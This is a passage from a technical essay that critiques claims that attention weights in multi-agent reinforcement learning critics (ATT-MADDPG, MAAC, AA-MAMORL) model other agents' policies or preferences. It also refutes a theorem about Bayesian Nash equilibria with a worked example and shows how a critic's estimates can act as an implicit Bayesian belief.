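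| Robot 1 goes to | Robot 2 goes to red | Robot 2 goes to blue | Average if robot 2 picks red 70% of the time | Average if robot 2 picks red 20% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1 | 6 | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| blue | 5 | 0 | 3.5 | 1.0 |

When robot 2's policy changes, robot 1's best choice switches from blue to red. The four returns stay the same, and only the weights on them change.

The critic in ATT-MADDPG has the same structure. It has $K$ value heads, which are output branches and have nothing to do with the attention heads in MAAC. Each value head takes all the observations and agent $i$'s own action and produces an estimate $Q_i^k$, which is meant to apply to one joint action of the teammates. A separate layer turns the teammates' actions into a vector $h_i$. The critic compares this vector with each head's output to get the weights, and then adds up the heads:

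$$W_i^k = \frac{\exp(h_i \cdot Q_i^k)}{\sum_{m=1}^{K} \exp(h_i \cdot Q_i^m)}, \qquad Q_i^c = \sum_{k=1}^{K} W_i^k\, Q_i^k$$

In practice, each head outputs 32 numbers, and a final layer turns the weighted sum into a single value. Continuous actions allow infinitely many joint actions, so Mao and colleagues use only a few heads, four by default, and expect each head to cover a group of similar joint actions.

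This critic can represent the average. In the example, one head could learn the returns 1 and 5, and the other could learn 6 and 0. Weights of 0.7 and 0.3 would then give 2.5 and 3.5. Mao and colleagues add that the heads need not change when the teammates' policies do, so the critic can adapt quickly by changing its weights. This is only partly right, because each head's estimate includes later rewards, which depend on what the teammates do at later steps.

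### Higher scores and a plot of the weights

Mao and colleagues tested the method on simulated computer networks, in which routers split their traffic among several paths. The routers received more reward when the busiest link was less loaded, so they had to avoid crowding the same link. Over 20 runs, ATT-MADDPG achieved higher reward than MADDPG on a small network, and by a wider margin on a larger one. A version that kept the value heads but merged them without attention failed completely on the small network.

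They also ran two standard games 50 times each. Higher scores are better:

| Method | Cooperative navigation | Predator-prey |
|---|---|---|
| ATT-MADDPG, 2 heads | −1.279 | 3.986 |
| ATT-MADDPG, 4 heads | −1.268 | 3.589 |
| ATT-MADDPG, 8 heads | −1.322 | 3.012 |
| ATT-MADDPG, 16 heads | −1.317 | 3.004 |
| MADDPG | −1.767 | 1.920 |
| Simple greedy rule | −2.105 | 1.903 |
| Value heads without attention | −2.825 | 1.899 |

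The gains over MADDPG are large, but it is much less clear that they come from modelling the teammates' policies. More heads should allow a finer description of a joint policy. On the small network, reward did rise with the number of heads, with a big jump at eight. In predator-prey, however, two heads did best. Two heads can sort the teammates' movements into only two groups, so the gain there did not come from a detailed model of the teammates.

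The version without attention is also hard to interpret. In Mao and colleagues' description, the teammates' actions enter the critic only through $h_i$, which is part of the attention module. If removing the module also removed $h_i$, the critic never received those actions, and this alone could explain its failure. Lack of attention can't be the whole explanation, because MADDPG also has no attention and did much better.

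The most direct evidence is a plot by Mao and colleagues of one router's head estimates and weights for 30 steps, out of 3,000 sampled from the replay buffer. They say they did not cherry-pick the 30. Head 4 had by far the largest weights and the smoothest estimates. Head 1 had small weights, and its estimates varied widely.

Mao and colleagues suggest that head 4 may stand for a large set of ordinary traffic splits, say between 0.3 and 0.7, which routers choose often and which make little difference to the reward. They suggest that head 1 may stand for a small set of crucial splits, say between 0.8 and 0.9. This is possible, but the plot would look similar if head 4 had learned a general-purpose estimate and the other heads small corrections to it. The sampled steps included the routers' actions, so they could have counted how often each range of splits occurred and compared the counts with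 the weights, but they don't report doing so.

### The critic already receives the actions

A deeper problem with the argument is that the critic receives the teammates' actions as inputs, so it does not need to average over them. Agent $i$ has to average in the equation because it does not have access to its teammates' upcoming actions.

Suppose both robots go to red. The correct value for this step is 1, so an estimate of 2.5 would be an error, and training pushes the critic's estimate towards 1. With the two heads from the example, the best weights are therefore as close as possible to 1 and 0 when robot 2 goes to red, and to 0 and 1 when it goes to blue, however often it does either. The weights then encode the action robot 2 has just taken, which the critic received as input.

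Over many steps, these weights would average 0.7 and 0.3, the same as robot 2's action probabilities, so even a close match between average weights and action frequencies would be weak evidence that the critic had modelled a policy.

A better test would swap in a different teammate. Suppose one version of robot 2 always goes to red and another goes there 70% of the time. On any step where both versions go to red from the same position, a trained critic receives identical inputs and must produce identical weights, so the weights can't be used to tell the two policies apart. Further training with a new teammate could change the weights, but the loss would still favour weights that fit the action taken.

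The actors in ATT-MADDPG are also deterministic, so apart from exploration noise, each teammate has only one possible action for a given observation. Modelling a teammate's policy would mean predicting that action from the observation, which the critic does not need to do.

Training doesn't tie a particular head to a particular action, either. Heads with values 1 and 6 and weights 0.7 and 0.3 give an estimate of 2.5, as do heads with values 2 and 3 and equal weights. The loss depends only on the final estimate, so it is the same in both cases. Mao and colleagues also argue that the weights must be able to represent the teammates' joint policy because they sum to 1, but the outputs of every softmax sum to 1, including MAAC's weights over agents.

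If this critic reflects its teammates' policies, it probably does so in its value estimates, because these include later rewards. The attention weights do not show this directly.

### A network trained to predict actions

MADDPG's optional model of another agent's policy, which Lowe and colleagues trained alongside the critic, makes a useful contrast. Agent $i$'s model of agent $j$, written $\hat{\mu}_i^j$, has this loss:

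$$\mathcal{L} = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\, \log \hat{\mu}_i^j(a_j \mid o_j) + \lambda H(\hat{\mu}_i^j) \,\right]$$

The first term makes the loss smaller when the model gave a high probability to the action that agent $j$ took. The second term, the entropy $H$ multiplied by $\lambda$ (0.001 in the experiments), slightly favours less certain predictions. Unlike ATT-MADDPG's critic, the model does not receive agent $j$'s action, so it has to predict that action.

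Suppose robot 2 goes to red 70% of the time in some situation. The average log-probability of what robot 2 does is −0.61 if the model predicts red with probability 0.7, −0.69 if it predicts 0.5, and −0.76 if it predicts 0.9. Leaving aside the small entropy term, the loss is lowest when the predicted probabilities match the real ones. ATT-MADDPG's loss has no term that trains the attention weights to match the real probabilities.

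Lowe and colleagues updated these models with the latest samples before each critic update, then used the predicted policies in the critic's target. They also measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the predicted and true policies, which is 0 when the two are identical. This measurement could show that a model was wrong, and they used it to find that the speaker's model of the listener was poor. Mao and colleagues report no such measurement for their attention weights.

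### The dispute over attention as explanation

Many text classifiers use attention to weight the words of a document. In 2019, natural language processing researchers had a similar disagreement about whether the highest-weighted words are the reasons for a classifier's decision.

Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, found that attention weights often fail to explain a model's predictions. The weights frequently did not correlate with gradient-based importance, which measures how much a small change to each word's input would change the output. They also shuffled the attention weights in trained classifiers, and searched for weights that differed as much as possible from the learned ones while barely changing the prediction. Very different weights often gave equivalent predictions.

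Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the results on correlation convincing but objected to the swaps. A classifier learns the parameters that compute its attention weights together with all its other parameters, so weights substituted separately for each document may not correspond to any classifier that training could produce. They also argued that a second possible explanation doesn't rule out the first. The average film review in one of the datasets has 179 words, and many ways of combining 179 numbers are bound to give the same score.

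They proposed tests of their own, including these three:

- **Uniform weights.** If a classifier does as well with equal weights, there is little for the learned weights to explain. In sorting news articles, equal weights scored 0.960 and learned ones 0.964 on a measure of accuracy whose maximum is 1. In predicting diabetes from hospital notes, the gap was larger, 0.706 against 0.775.
- **Repeated training.** Retraining from eight random starting points shows how much the weights vary anyway. For patients without diabetes they varied a lot, so the very different weights that Jain and Wallace had found there were less impressive.
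- **Transplanted weights.** Wiegreffe and Pinter imposed the learned weights on a simpler network that processes each word without its neighbours. On the diabetes task it scored 0.753 with these weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a classifier trained to attend differently. The learned weights contained information about the words that was useful outside the original classifier.

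These tests can be adapted to critics, which also reduce many inputs to one number. The first, which makes the weights uniform, has already been run on MAAC, and the learned weights made a clear difference only in Rover-Tower. In ATT-MADDPG, uniform weights would remove the critic's access to the teammates' actions, so a lower score would show that those actions matter but not what the weights represent. Retraining would be more informative, because if one head really represents traffic splits between 0.3 and 0.7, some head should do so in every run.

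The dispute remains unsettled, and *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention* (2026), which studies language models, still describes it as contested. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) reviews the distinction between plausible explanations, which fit human intuition, and faithful ones, which correctly describe how the model reaches its output. Looking at weights can show only that an explanation is plausible. To show that it is faithful, researchers have to change something and observe the effect. The claim that head 4 handles ordinary traffic splits is plausible, but nobody has shown it to be faithful.

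### Tests on agents that act

Lusvarghi and Gozalvez (2026), in *Attention Is Not Relevance*, studied a driving system that uses attention over the surrounding vehicles and pedestrians. In more than 80,000 simulated scenes, they removed each object in turn and measured how the planned speed and path changed. They counted an object as relevant if its removal changed the speed by more than 2 metres per second or moved the path by more than 1.5 metres on average. The system learned by imitating an expert driver and not from rewards, but the same test would suit a critic well.

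On straight single-lane roads with one relevant object, attention identified it 98.3% of the time. In scenes with two relevant objects, it identified only about 48% of them. False alarms were also common. Even with the threshold set to reduce them, when attention identified one object on a straight single-lane road, that object was relevant only 27.9% of the time. Attention tended to fall on the vehicle directly ahead, whether or not that vehicle affected the plan. Lusvarghi and Gozalvez suggest that this tendency may come from the expert, which adjusts its speed to the vehicle in front.

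Benabdelouahad, Hacini and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Conditioned Attention*, did use reinforcement learning. They compared three driving agents with the same architecture and training data but different rewards, and measured how much attention each one gave to the markers of its planned route:

| What the agent's reward covered | Attention to the route |
|---|---|
| Collisions, leaving the road, running red lights | 7.1% |
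| The same, plus following the route | 33.5% |
| All of these, plus keeping clear of other vehicles, speed and comfort | 16.4% |

The first figure comes from only three scenarios, and the other two come from 50. The agent with the fullest reward also gave more attention to other road users than the second agent (5.6% against 4.2%). In some scenarios, its attention to them rose as a collision became more likely, while the second agent's attention fell.

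These results are hard to reconcile with the idea that attention weights describe other agents' policies. The two agents started from the same recorded traffic but had different rewards. The comparison isn't perfect, because the agents drove differently and ended up in different situations. Benabdelouahad and colleagues say they are studying how rewards shape attention, not whether attention explains decisions.

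Measures of an agent's attention can match its behaviour. *Revealing the Learning Process in Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Attention-Oriented Metrics* (Beylier, Hofmann and Scherf, 2024) studied agents playing versions of the video game Pong, two of which had a second ball. It measured attention by tracing a network's output back to the parts of the screen that contributed to it, which is different from using a softmax weight. In tests where the agents could reach only one of the two balls, their preferences matched the relative attention they gave to each ball.

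Tests like this are still rare for systems in which several agents learn together. In *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Poupart, Beynier and Maudet (2025) call work on interpreting these systems "anecdotal" and call for robust ways to evaluate it.

### Relevance to the value estimate

MAAC's training adjusts the weights only to improve the return estimates, so a high weight on robot 2 in robot 1's critic suggests that robot 2's observation and action help to predict robot 1's return. For example, each rover's critic gave a high weight to the rover's partner tower.

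Relevance of this kind depends little on the other agent's policy. A broken-down robot that blocks a narrow corridor may warrant a high weight even though it does nothing. A robot following an elaborate policy at the far end of the building may warrant a weight near zero. The weight on robot 2 can also change when robot 1's rewards change, even if robot 2's policy stays the same.

The attention weight is an incomplete measure even of robot 2's relevance, because the critic multiplies it by a vector computed from robot 2's embedding. If that vector is close to zero, a large weight adds almost nothing to the sum. A researcher can measure how much robot 2 matters to the estimate by changing its observation or action, or removing the robot, and recording how much the estimate changes.

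## The claim that the critic learns a belief about other agents' objectives

Li and colleagues, whose agents each weight their rewards differently, claim that the critic learns the other agents' objectives as well as what they will do. This is a stronger claim for attention than Mao and colleagues made.

Li and colleagues call their method Agent-Attention Multi-Agent Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning (AA-MAMORL). They posted it online in November 2025 and published it in 2026 at AAAI, a large AI conference.

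### The argument for modelling preferences

In this setting, no agent knows the others' preference vectors. Li and colleagues compare this to a large company in which one employee needs money and another cares more about learning new skills.

They argue that the value of an agent's action depends on what the other agents do, which depends on those agents' private preferences. The agents are therefore playing a game with incomplete information, for which the standard solution is a Bayesian Nash equilibrium. An ordinary centralised critic forms beliefs about the other agents' policies, but it will fail to capture these policies without information about the preferences behind them. So, they conclude, the agents need either direct access to everyone's preferences or a structured model of them.

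They cite *GTDE* (Li, Wang and Xu, 2025) for the idea that ordinary critics form beliefs about policies. *GTDE* divides agents into groups during training, so that each agent's value estimate uses the observation histories of only some agents. In a game with 495 agents, each one used information from about 104 on average. This result concerns how much information a critic needs and does not involve beliefs about policies.

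Li and colleagues propose one method for random preferences and another, AA-MAMORL, for preferences that depend on what an agent observes. The first method gives every agent's preference vector to all the actors and critics. The agents then have to communicate their preferences while they act, so execution is no longer decentralised. In AA-MAMORL, only the critic receives everyone's preferences, and each actor works from its own agent's observation.

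### What is new in the critic

The attention step works much as it does in MAAC, except that each agent also attends to itself. The important changes are that each agent's embedding now encodes its preference vector as well as its observation and action, and that the critic outputs one value per reward for each agent instead of a single number.

Suppose the critic estimates that a certain move will bring robot 2 a return of 9 in landmark points and −4 in energy. To train the robot's actor, the system multiplies these estimates by the robot's preference vector. The move is worth 0.9 × 9 − 0.1 × 4 = 7.7 to an eager robot and 0.2 × 9 − 0.8 × 4 = −1.4 to a frugal one.

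The loss is the usual squared error, with vectors in place of single numbers:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}\,\big\|\, Q_i(s, a, W) - \left(r_i + \gamma\, Q_i(s', a', W')\right) \big\|^2$$

Here $W$ is the list of all the agents' preference vectors, and $r_i$ is the vector of agent $i$'s rewards. The loss has no term for predicting another agent's preferences or actions. To compute the target, the system also evaluates the actions that agent $i$ might take under other preference vectors and uses the action that scores best under the agent's actual preferences, a technique called generalised policy improvement.

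Multiplying the estimates by the current preference vector is exact only if the preferences stay the same for the rest of the episode. In AA-MAMORL, they change with the observations. Suppose robot 2 is frugal because its battery is low, but it is about to reach a charger and become eager. It uses 1 unit of energy now and gets 10 landmark points after charging. Without discounting, the current weights give a value of 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2. Weighting each reward by the preferences at the time it arrives gives 0.9 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 8.2. A single-output critic trained on rewards that were already weighted would learn 8.2. So although AA-MAMORL is about modelling preferences, its actor update does not account for future changes in an agent's own preferences.

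The paper is also somewhat unclear about which critic produced the results. In the main text, robot 2's embedding contains its own observation, action and preferences. In the implementation details, Li and colleagues describe embeddings that take in the global state and all the actions and preferences. In that version, robot 3's embedding would also contain robot 2's preferences, so the attention weight on robot 2 could not measure how much robot 2's preferences matter.

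### Whether there is anything to infer

In the experiments, each agent's preference vector is a fixed linear function of its observation, and the function differs between agents. The preferences can therefore be worked out from the observations, and the critic also receives them directly as inputs. In the caption to their diagram of the critic, Li and colleagues write that "each agent's preference and policy are accessible to others" in the attention layer.

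If robot 1's critic has just received robot 2's preference vector, (0.2, 0.8), any belief about that vector would have to assign it a probability of 1, leaving no uncertainty for evidence to reduce.

In fact, the agents' objectives do not vary at all in these experiments. Agent $i$'s score for one time step is

$$R_i(s, a) = g_i(o_i)^\top r_i(s, a)$$

where $g_i$ is the fixed function that turns the agent's observation into its preference vector. The observation depends on the state, so the whole expression depends only on the state and the joint action. This makes it an ordinary reward function, of the kind that MADDPG was built to handle. A robot that is frugal below 20% charge and eager above it has a single objective, which happens to include a rule about batteries. Its preference vector changes from one moment to the next, but its objective is the same in every episode, so there is nothing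 about it to infer from behaviour.

A weaker version of the claim may well be true. The critic could learn how agents with known preferences tend to behave. For example, it could learn that robot 2 tends to stay put when it puts a high weight on energy, and that this leaves a landmark free for robot 1. Li and colleagues describe the critic as modelling "preference-policy dependencies", which fits this reading.

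They don't test even this version directly. One direct test would be to change only robot 2's preference input and record how robot 1's value estimate changes. They also report no probe of the critic's internal activations. A probe that recovered robot 2's preferences would not show much here, because the critic receives those preferences as input and could simply be passing them along.

### Results in nine games

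Li and colleagues tested AA-MAMORL in nine games, with ten random seeds per method. Five of the games add a reward for saving energy to games from the particle simulator that Lowe and colleagues used for MADDPG. These five are Spread (cooperative navigation), Adversary (physical deception), Push (keep-away), Tag (predator-prey), and Reference, in which agents tell each other which landmark to go to.

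The other four come from a public collection that Felten, Ucak and colleagues (2024) introduced in *MOMAland*. In Surround, Escort and Catch, agents move in three dimensions and try to stay close to a target while keeping their distance from one another. The target stays still in Surround, moves in a straight line in Escort, and flees in Catch. In Walker, walking robots carry a package together and try to keep it steady.

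The main measure is global utility, where higher is better. For each agent, Li and colleagues weight the returns by the agent's preferences, then average over all agents and 128 starting states. The table shows the mean and standard deviation across seeds for four of the six methods.

| Game | AA-MAMORL | Global preference | Individual preference | MADDPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catch | 528.1 ± 26.7 | 255.9 ± 91.4 | 161.0 ± 2.4 | 397.8 ± 2.7 |
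| Escort | 613.8 ± 90.8 | 569.9 ± 0.6 | 290.0 ± 3.4 | 316.0 ± 7.4 |
| Surround | 615.7 ± 58.9 | 436.1 ± 1.2 | 225.7 ± 33.8 | 405.4 ± 0.3 |
| Walker | −25.8 ± 6.8 | −31.4 ± 21.1 | −102.4 ± 0.0 | −100.9 ± 0.1 |
| Adversary | −26.9 ± 2.4 | −64.5 ± 6.2 | −160.8 ± 34.3 | −150.0 ± 16.4 |
| Push | −21.1 ± 1.9 | −40.6 ± 15.7 | −216.6 ± 54.2 | −202.1 ± 19.2 |
| Reference | −51.1 ± 2.2 | −67.7 ± 9.7 | −109.1 ± 15.1 | −265.7 ± 431.6 |
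| Spread | −53.8 ± 0.6 | −128.3 ± 38.7 | −130.7 ± 25.9 | −198.0 ± 42.8 |
| Tag | −15.0 ± 1.5 | −57.8 ± 15.4 | −145.2 ± 33.7 | −105.1 ± 17.2 |

In the "global preference" variant, the actors receive every agent's preferences. "Individual preference" agents learn only from their own observations and preferences. The MADDPG baseline first combines each agent's rewards into one number. The table leaves out two methods, GPI-PD, which was designed for a single agent, and MO-MIX, which is for teams with shared preferences.

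AA-MAMORL had the highest average global utility in all nine games, even counting the two methods left out of the table. Its lead over the global-preference variant is large in Catch and Spread. In Walker, the difference of 5.6 is small compared with the variation between seeds and could easily be due to chance. Li and colleagues call the two methods comparable in Walker, Push and Reference.

They also report hypervolume, which measures the quality and variety of the trade-offs a method finds. Felten and colleagues define it as the size of the region between a deliberately bad reference point and the best results found. Suppose a method finds one policy that scores 8 for landmarks and −2 for energy, and another that scores 5 and −1. With a reference point of (0, −5), the policies cover rectangles with areas of 24 and 20, which overlap by 15, so the hypervolume is 29.

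AA-MAMORL had the highest hypervolume in six of the nine games. GPI-PD beat it in Catch, by 251.6 to 215.8, and in Escort, by 385.1 to 184.8. In Reference, the global-preference variant scored 784.2, MO-MIX 763.0 and AA-MAMORL 749.8. These scores are close given the variation between seeds. Global utility is more relevant to claims about preferences, because hypervolume does not reflect which trade-offs the agents want. Felten and colleagues caution that there are few, if any, established ways to evaluate a set of trade-offs when agents have separate rewards and unknown utility functions.

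### What the comparisons isolate

The comparison with the global-preference variant cannot show the benefit of a critic that knows or infers the other agents' preferences, because both critics receive those preferences as inputs. AA-MAMORL's actors receive fewer inputs, and its critic uses attention and shares parameters across all agents, while the global-preference variant has a separate critic for each agent and no attention. Any of these differences could explain AA-MAMORL's higher scores.

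In Catch, Escort and Surround, the difference in scores probably comes from how the networks were built or trained, not from what the actors could know. Felten and colleagues list these three games as fully observable, and each agent observes the positions of itself, its teammates and the target. An actor could therefore work out what its teammates observe and, because the functions $g_i$ are fixed, learn to compute their preferences. The extra inputs in the global-preference variant add no new information in these games, yet in Catch the variant scored less than half as much as AA-MAMORL and well below MADDPG.

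Li and colleagues attribute the poor result in Catch to a lack of consensus among the agents in the global-preference variant, but earlier in the paper they argue that access to everyone's preferences promotes consensus. They don't report a measurement that could settle the matter.

The AA-MAMORL paper also presents the low scores of the individual-preference agents as support for its theorem about unobserved preferences. But that theorem concerns random preferences, and every preference in these experiments is a function of an observation. A more serious problem is that AA-MAMORL's actors receive no more information than the individual-preference actors. An equilibrium is a property of the agents' policies, and the critic is used only in training. If the individual-preference agents could not reach an equilibrium for lack of information, AA-MAMORL's agents couldn't either. The large difference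 in their scores is therefore evidence that AA-MAMORL trains its actors better, which a centralised critic can do without any belief about other agents' objectives.

MADDPG is a more natural comparison, since it has a centralised critic and actors without access to the other agents' private preferences. But AA-MAMORL differs from it in several ways, including attention and separate values for each reward. Li and colleagues attribute MADDPG's low scores mainly to combining the rewards into one number, but they do not test that difference alone.

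A few further experiments would make the results much easier to interpret:

- **The same critic without attention.** This version would keep AA-MAMORL's actors, its preference inputs and its separate value for each reward, but join the inputs into one long vector. A version with uniform attention weights would help to separate the benefit of learned weights from that of shared parameters.
- **The same critic without preference inputs.** The observations would still determine the preferences, so a drop in performance would show that receiving them directly makes learning easier. If performance stayed the same, the critic might have learned to read them from the observations, or might not need them.
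- **Shuffled preferences.** The critic would receive each agent's preferences from some other, randomly chosen time step. If this made no difference, the preference inputs could hardly explain the method's success.
- **Hidden preferences.** A new random preference vector would go to each agent's own actor at the start of every episode, and the critic would receive a record of behaviour in place of the vectors. Only this experiment would require the critic to infer preferences.

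### The theorem about unobserved preferences

Li and colleagues consider hidden preferences in their theory but not in their experiments. In the theory, agents' preference vectors are independent and uniformly distributed, and each agent knows this distribution but gets no information about the others' actual preferences. Their theorem is that Bayesian Nash equilibrium is "inapplicable" to this case. They conclude that reaching an equilibrium requires access to everyone's preferences or a structured model of them.

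The theorem is false. Bayesian Nash equilibrium is meant for games in which players don't know one another's objectives, and Harsanyi (1967) began *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III. Part I* with this problem. If player 1 doesn't know player 2's payoff function, player 1's choice depends on what they expect it to be. It also depends on what player 1 thinks player 2 expects player 1's payoff function to be, and so on without end.

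Harsanyi avoided this infinite regress by imagining a lottery that assigns every player a type. Each player knows the lottery's odds but sees only their own type, and judges an action by its average payoff over the other players' possible types. In one of Harsanyi's examples, two firms compete on price without knowing each other's costs. In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players Part II* (1968), he showed that any Nash equilibrium of the game with the lottery gives an equilibrium of the original game.

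Li and colleagues define types, strategies and equilibrium in much the same way. Their proof also correctly shows that an agent with no information about the others' preferences should hold a uniform belief. They then mistakenly argue that the average payoff over the others' types does not exist, because the other agents' strategies are not measurable with respect to agent $i$'s own type.

Roughly, a quantity is measurable with respect to a type if knowing the type is enough to determine the quantity. Robot 1's type does not determine what robot 2 will do, but it doesn't have to for the average over robot 2's types to exist, just as anyone can work out that the expected roll of a die is 3.5 without knowing how it will land. The average does require robot 2's action to be a measurable function of robot 2's type, and Li and colleagues' definition of a strategy already guarantees this. *Existence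 of Bayesian Equilibria in Incomplete Information Games without Common Priors* (Kojevnikov and Song, 2025) sets up expected payoffs in the same way, with each player's strategy depending only on that player's own type.

If the objection were right, it would also refute the theorem that AA-MAMORL relies on. Under that theorem, an equilibrium exists when each agent's preference is a function of its private observation. But agent $i$ does not necessarily know what agent $j$ observes, so agent $i$'s type does not determine agent $j$'s action there either. The proof correctly averages over the other agents' observations. Li and colleagues also have a theorem for the case in which agents observe one another's preferences. The objection would apply there too, because the agents' observations remain private.

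General existence results for equilibria cover the case that the theorem rules out. Milgrom and Weber (1985), in *Distributional Strategies for Games with Incomplete Information*, proved that mixed-strategy equilibria, in which players can randomise, exist in a broad class of games with private types. Balder (1988), in *Generalized Equilibrium Results for Games with Incomplete Information*, improved the result and stated it for behavioural strategies, which Li and colleagues also use.

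Milgrom and Weber's result places a condition on the joint distribution of the players' types. As Kojevnikov and Song explain, any event that would have probability zero if the types were independent must also have probability zero under the actual joint distribution. Independent types always satisfy this condition, so it holds when the players' preferences are independent and they have no other private information.

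The condition can fail when two players observe the same continuously varying signal, such as preferences that everyone observes. Li and colleagues can avoid this problem by treating each set of observed preferences as a separate game. Still, the standard theorem applies more directly to the case they rule out than to the one they accept.

### An equilibrium with private preferences

A small example shows that an equilibrium can exist under the theorem's assumptions. Two agents each choose a number between 0 and 1. Agent 1 wants its number $x_1$ to be close to agent 2's number $x_2$, but also close to 1. Agent 2 wants its number to be close to agent 1's, but also close to 0. Each has a private weight, $w_1$ or $w_2$, on being close to the other agent, and puts the rest of its weight on its own favourite number. Their losses, which they want to keep as low as possible, are

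$$L_1 = w_1 (x_1 - x_2)^2 + (1 - w_1)(x_1 - 1)^2$$

$$L_2 = w_2 (x_2 - x_1)^2 + (1 - w_2)\, x_2^2$$

The weights are independent and uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and neither agent gets any information about the other's weight. If we count losses as negative rewards, each agent has two rewards and a preference vector $(w_i, 1 - w_i)$, as in the theorem.

Agent 1 does not know $x_2$, so it minimises its expected loss. Setting the derivative with respect to $x_1$ to zero gives

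$$w_1\left(x_1 - \mathbb{E}[x_2]\right) + (1 - w_1)(x_1 - 1) = 0$$

and therefore $x_1 = w_1\, \mathbb{E}[x_2] + 1 - w_1$. The same calculation for agent 2 gives $x_2 = w_2\, \mathbb{E}[x_1]$. Each agent needs only the other's average action, which follows from the uniform distribution. The average weight is one half, so

$$\mathbb{E}[x_1] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}[x_2] + \tfrac{1}{2}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[x_2] = \tfrac{1}{2}\, \mathbb{E}[x_1]$$

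The solution is $\mathbb{E}[x_1] = 2/3$ and $\mathbb{E}[x_2] = 1/3$. The equilibrium strategies are therefore

$$x_1 = 1 - \tfrac{2}{3} w_1, \qquad x_2 = \tfrac{2}{3} w_2$$

For example, if $w_1$ is 0.5, agent 1 chooses 0.667 and has an expected loss of about 0.130. Choosing 0.6 would raise the expected loss to 0.134, and choosing 0.7 to 0.131. Because each agent always has exactly one best choice, this is the only equilibrium.

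Neither agent has observed or inferred the other's weight. The theorem's assumptions already include the distribution of weights, so the theorem would contradict itself if that distribution counted as a structured model of the other agent's preferences.

### What observing preferences changes

Observing the other agent's preferences is still useful, and it can change the best action considerably. Suppose that $w_1$ is 0.5 and $w_2$ is 0.9. If the weights are private, agent 1 chooses 0.667 and agent 2 chooses 0.6. If both agents know both weights, they can respond to each other's actual choice instead of an average:

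$$x_1 = 0.5\, x_2 + 0.5, \qquad x_2 = 0.9\, x_1$$

This gives $x_1 \approx 0.909$ and $x_2 \approx 0.818$. Agent 1 can stay much closer to its favourite number because it knows that agent 2 cares a lot about being nearby. Part of the change comes from agent 2 also learning agent 1's weight. If only agent 1 learned the other's weight, and agent 2 still chose 0.6, agent 1's best choice would be 0.8.

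The table compares these two equilibria with the pair of actions that minimises the sum of the losses. The sums may differ slightly from the separate losses added together because of rounding.

| | $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Agent 1's loss | Agent 2's loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium with private weights | 0.667 | 0.600 | 0.058 | 0.040 | 0.098 |
| Equilibrium with observed weights | 0.909 | 0.818 | 0.008 | 0.074 | 0.083 |
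| Lowest possible sum | 0.843 | 0.787 | 0.014 | 0.065 | 0.079 |

With these weights, making the preferences observable lowers the sum of the losses but nearly doubles agent 2's loss. Li and colleagues are therefore right that information about preferences can matter a great deal, even though an equilibrium does not require it. AA-MAMORL gives this information only to the critic, so its practical value depends on how much of it reaches the actors through training.

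The last row of the table shows why a high global utility is not evidence of an equilibrium. The pair with the lowest sum isn't an equilibrium, because agent 1 could reduce its own loss by moving from 0.843 to 0.893. Li and colleagues set out to maximise the sum of all the agents' utilities, but they interpret AA-MAMORL's higher scores as convergence towards a Bayesian Nash equilibrium, which is a different goal. In Tag, Push and Adversary, each side succeeds largely at the other's expense, so the average over both sides is also a poor measure of how well either one is playing.

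Their theorems concern whether an equilibrium exists, not whether training reaches it, so they do not fill this gap. A direct test would freeze all but one of the trained agents, continue training that one on its own utility, and measure how much that utility increases. A large increase would show that the agents were not at an equilibrium. A small one would be evidence that they were close to one, provided the extra training was good enough to find improvements.

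## What a value estimate can reveal about another agent's objective

AA-MAMORL's critic receives the other agents' preferences as inputs, so it does not need to infer them. If robot 2's objective were instead hidden and changed from episode to episode, robot 1's critic might learn something like a belief about that objective, depending on what lowers the training loss.

### The average that minimises squared error

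Take all the training steps on which the critic receives the same input $x$. The returns $G$ that follow will differ, partly by chance and partly because $x$ leaves out things that matter. The critic has to output a single number $q$ for all of these steps, and its average squared error has two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[(q - G)^2 \mid x\right] = \left(q - \mathbb{E}[G \mid x]\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(G \mid x)$$

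The critic's output has no effect on the variance, so the error is lowest when $q$ equals the average return. If robot 2 can have several types $\theta$, this average is

$$\mathbb{E}[G \mid x] = \sum_\theta P(\theta \mid x)\; \mathbb{E}[G \mid x, \theta]$$

Here $P(\theta \mid x)$ is the posterior probability of each type given the input, computed by Bayes' rule with each type's frequency in training as the prior. A critic with the lowest possible error therefore outputs an average weighted by this posterior, although no term in the loss refers to types.

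Lyu, Baisero and colleagues (2024), in *On Centralized Critics in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give the same formula for hidden states in cooperative games. The value of a history is the average value over the possible states, weighted by their probabilities given that history. A hidden objective can be treated as part of the state, and the algebra also works for agents with separate rewards. Their analysis assumes perfectly accurate critics, which they acknowledge is unrealistic.

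A critic can hold an implicit belief in the sense that its estimates respond to evidence as if it had applied Bayes' rule. The formula does not specify how the network computes those estimates.

### One move and three moves

Suppose robot 2 is equally likely to be a red-seeker or a blue-seeker. At each step it moves towards its own landmark with probability 0.8 and towards the other one with probability 0.2. Robot 1 is heading for blue, and its return will be 10 if robot 2 is a red-seeker and 0 if it is a blue-seeker. The critic receives some number of robot 2's moves and no other information about the past.

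| Moves the critic receives | Probability of a red-seeker | Best estimate of robot 1's return |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.50 | 5.00 |
| one towards red | 0.80 | 8.00 |
| two towards red | 0.94 | 9.41 |
| three towards red | 0.985 | 9.85 |
| two towards red, one towards blue | 0.80 | 8.00 |

For three moves towards red, the probability is

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.8^3}{0.5 \times 0.8^3 + 0.5 \times 0.2^3} = \frac{0.512}{0.520} \approx 0.985$$

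Using this evidence lowers the loss considerably. A critic that always outputs 5 has an average squared error of 25. With one move as evidence, the lowest possible error is 16, and with three moves it is about 8.5.

The network could count robot 2's moves towards red and subtract its moves towards blue. Each additional move towards red multiplies the odds that robot 2 is a red-seeker by four, so this difference determines the posterior. It would therefore qualify as an implicit belief, even if nothing in the network looks like a probability distribution.

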